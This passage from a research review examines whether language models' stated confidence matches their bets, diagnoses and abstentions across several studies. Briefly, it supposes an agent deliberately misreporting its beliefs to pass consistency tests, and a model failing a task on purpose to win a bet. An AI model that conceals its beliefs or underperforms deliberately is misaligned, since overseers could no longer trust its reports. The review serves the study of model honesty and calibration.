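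Pal and colleagues first tested whether the models could choose the right side of such bets, using a fair coin at market probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Six of the seven models always did, and the seventh, Gemma 2 9B, chose the wrong side in two of four cases. On the Metaculus questions, no model chose the side implied by its own probability more than 79% of the time. The GPT models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time.

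Random slips can't explain that last result, because bets placed at random would match the report half the time. The bets were also consistent with each other. When Pal and colleagues changed the instructions from maximising expected money to maximising the expected logarithm of money, which calls for smaller bets, the directions of the two sets of bets had a correlation of about 90%. A stable belief that differs from the report would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of always backing "no" or the market's favourite. The models may also have learned something from the market's probability, but this explains smaller bets better than bets on the wrong side, because an agent that moves from 0.8 part of the way towards a market probability of 0.6 should still back the event.

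Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are partly right. The usual ways of asking for a probability may miss the probability that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence to find. They also tested whether models looked up answers they were unsure of and defended answers they were sure of. In both tasks, the models' behavior agreed only moderately with their confidence. Across all the tests, well-calibrated models were barely more consistent than poorly calibrated ones (average correlation 0.17), though seven models are too few to establish much.

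They also compared ways of measuring confidence. Sampling several answers gave the best average agreement with behaviour, 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, and asking for a probability gave 0.36. They used sampling only in the task where a user challenged the model's answer, and asked for probabilities only in the other two tasks, so the difference may come from the tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about consistency. Each model estimated its chance of solving a programming task, then accepted or declined a contract that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. To maximise expected money, a model should accept whenever its estimate is above one half. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but that the estimates were too high,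 so the models accepted too many contracts they couldn't fulfil.

Pal and colleagues told the models what to maximise, whereas Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's utility function from its choices. Inferring the utility function makes agreement easier to find, because a cautious utility function can explain why a model declines a contract that its probability estimate favours.

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, and the model could remember its earlier results. They chose tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, but its stated chance of success had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. The researchers interpret this as strong risk aversion. It could equally be that the model's belief had fallen further than its stated chance.

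Offering the opposite bet would help separate these explanations. Once the model submits a solution, the observer could offer it a contract that pays $1 if the solution is wrong and costs $1 if it is right. A risk-averse model that still thinks its solution is probably right would decline, while a model that now thinks it is probably wrong would be more likely to accept. The observer has to wait for the solution because otherwise the model could fail on purpose to win the bet.

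### Decisions that reveal more than the report

An observer can sometimes tell that an agent's reports and bets disagree without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose an agent reports a 0.6 probability of red for each of a hundred bags and takes the ticket on red for half of them. If 80% of those tickets win, and only 40% of the tickets it declined would have won, the agent knew something about the bags that it left out of its reports.

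Yamin and colleagues turn this into two conditions. First, among cases with the same stated probability, the agent's decision should not help to predict the event. Second, as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the event happens. They prove that if both conditions hold, the reports and decisions could have come from a nearly rational agent with those beliefs. The conditions allow for agents that choose partly at random, including those with an entropy bonus.

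They tested four versions of language models on four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes and the causes of fever and crying in children. In one context the model stated a probability that the patient had the condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The only clear violation of the second condition was by Llama on the fever task.

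A model can fail the first condition without hiding anything. Suppose a model rounds its reports to the nearest tenth, so it reports 0.6 whether it believes 0.56 or 0.64. At a threshold of 0.6, it takes the ticket only in the second case. If its beliefs are accurate, the tickets it takes win 64% of the time and those it declines would have won 56%. The decision therefore helps to predict the draw, although each report is honest to the nearest tenth. Reports that vary randomly between contexts have a similar effect.

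Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. It could state a false probability and then act as if it believed it, and an observer can detect the concealed knowledge only if the agent uses it.

The study also told the models that a squared-error loss would apply to their stated probabilities. This changed the reports from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 by about as much as repeating the original question did, and it changed Llama's considerably more. A model that gives the same number with and without a proper score may already have been reporting its belief, or it may not respond to a score that has no consequences for it.

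### Sixteen answers and one belief

If a single report is only a rough measurement of a belief, an observer can take several measurements and estimate what they have in common. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine language models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in the game Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, was a werewolf
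- which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome

For each case, they asked for 16 answers. Three were probability reports: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One was an ordinary decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions at four probability thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%, each presented in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, they told the model in one prompt to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, they told it that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, they offered it a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A model that maximises expected value should make the same choice in all three.

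Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers to a case depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief. The model's stated probability should vary around this number, and its chance of acting should rise with it. To test the assumption, they estimated the belief in new cases from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the reports from the decisions.

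The measure of success was *concordance*, the chance that a prediction correctly orders two cases for which a model gave different answers. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models had concordances between 0.8 and 0.95, while less capable ones scored much lower. For the best models, the single stated number had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference.

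Smolin and Wilder also tested the method on new kinds of question. They fitted it to two domains and two of the three ways of presenting a threshold, then predicted decisions in the remaining domain and presentation. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, which is hard to explain unless some common quantity underlies the answers, whether or not one calls it a belief.

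But concordance measures only order. Suppose an agent always bets as if its belief were the square of the probability it states. It acts on 0.36 when it says 0.6, and on 0.64 when it says 0.8. Its reports put all the cases in the right order, so its concordance could be perfect. Yet it would decline a ticket priced at 0.5 on an event to which it had assigned a probability of 0.6.

To check the scale as well, Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief at which each model acted half the time and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. Of the three models they show results for, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B. In the weaker models, the estimated threshold also depended on the presentation, which is why they often declined to bet.

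If a model screens a patient under a 20% rule but declines the equivalent bet, a mistaken belief about the patient is unlikely to explain the difference, because the patient is the same in both cases. The model may have misinterpreted the bet, or it may be risk-averse. Smolin and Wilder don't try to decide between these explanations. They conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

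The thresholds never exceed one third, so the prompts do not test whether a model that reports a probability of 0.6 correctly declines when the threshold is 0.7. The method also can't distinguish a model that always overstates its probabilities from one with the wrong threshold, because the stated probability sets the scale of the estimated belief.

Pal and colleagues may have found less agreement partly because they tested older models. Their measure was also stricter, because a constant tendency to bet "no" puts a model on the wrong side of many markets even if it doesn't change how the model ranks the cases. The results of Yamin and colleagues are easier to reconcile. When Smolin and Wilder used all 16 answers to estimate the belief, the capable models' decisions added little information about the outcome. This suggests that decisions contain extra information partly because the reports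 are imprecise. However, the comparison somewhat understates what the decisions add, because those 16 answers include the decision itself.

### Stakes as a measure of confidence

An observer can also fix the odds and let the agent choose how much to bet. Todasco (2025) tried this with a fictional currency in a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Three language models predicted whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In one condition they only made predictions, and in the other they started with a million coins and also bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds.

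| Coins bet | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The largest bets were almost always right, so the stakes contained information that a yes or no would have omitted. But Todasco never asked for probabilities, so the study can't show whether the stakes agreed with the models' reports. A stake also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. At even odds, an agent maximising its expected coins should bet as much as possible on its surest predictions and little or nothing on the rest, while a more cautious agent with the same beliefs would spread its coins.

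The models' average holdings also grew from 1 million coins to 6.7 million over four rounds, while their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. They could therefore bet more when they were better informed, which may explain part of the pattern in the table.

Betting didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two got 22% and 38% right. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time, which is better than the predictors did with or without stakes. The predictors did not know these scores at the start, but they saw the results after every round.

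### Does confidence cause the decision?

Reports and decisions can agree without a belief causing either. A model might call a question difficult and decline to answer it because it has learned to do both when it sees certain words. To test for a causal link, researchers have to change the model's confidence and see whether its decisions change.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports such an experiment with Gemma 3 27B. The model could answer each multiple-choice question or abstain. The researchers recorded how its internal activity differed between confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted this difference while it answered new questions, a technique called *activation steering*. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards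 high confidence.

The intervention clearly changed the decisions, but whether it did so by changing a belief about the answer is less clear. The researchers defined a confident trial as one where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the option to abstain, so the difference they added may contain a direct push towards answering. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also includes the probability of abstaining. Since the model always chose its most probable option, this measure is very close to the decision.

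A separate part of the study avoids this problem by measuring GPT-4o's confidence in its answers before giving it the option to abstain. This earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. The prompt had told it to be careful but named no threshold, so this figure reflects how the model weighed a wrong answer against no answer.

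Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would give an answer to a user better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing what would come next. They then saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran calculated how often an answer given to the user had a higher confidence rating than a withheld one, and how often a correct answer had a higher rating than an incorrect one. The first figure was higher by an average of 0.16. For confidence calculated from token probabilities, the two figures were about equal.

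Such a gap doesn't show that the reports are wrong. Suppose an agent's answers have a 70% chance of being right in half of all cases and a 40% chance in the rest. It reports these probabilities exactly and commits only when the probability is above 50%. Its reports then predict its decisions perfectly, with a score of 1, but predict correctness with a score of only 0.65, because some answers given 70% are wrong and some given 40% are right. The gap is 0.35, although the agent is honest, well calibrated and consistent.

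Kumaran addresses this problem with a second test. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. He removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether a model would commit, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the answer.

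A sincere mistake would produce the same pattern. An agent that miscounts the balls in a bag carries the error into both its report and its choice of ticket, so the error helps to predict which ticket it takes but not which ball somebody draws. Similarly, stated confidence may be an accurate report of b even when b is a poor estimate of p. Kumaran allows that a poorly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence. His results give users good reason not to treat these models' stated confidence as a probability of being right, but they don't show that the models misreport what they believe.

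Reports and actions can therefore agree without being accurate. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this in a version of chess where a player wins by capturing a piece whose identity the opponent keeps secret and can change during the game. On every turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a move and stated how likely each opposing piece was to be the secret one. It made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability of at least one half. These captures fitted its stated beliefs, but only one took the secret piece. They are not a fair sample of all its beliefs, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the secret one. A model that took this into account would have stated lower probabilities for them.
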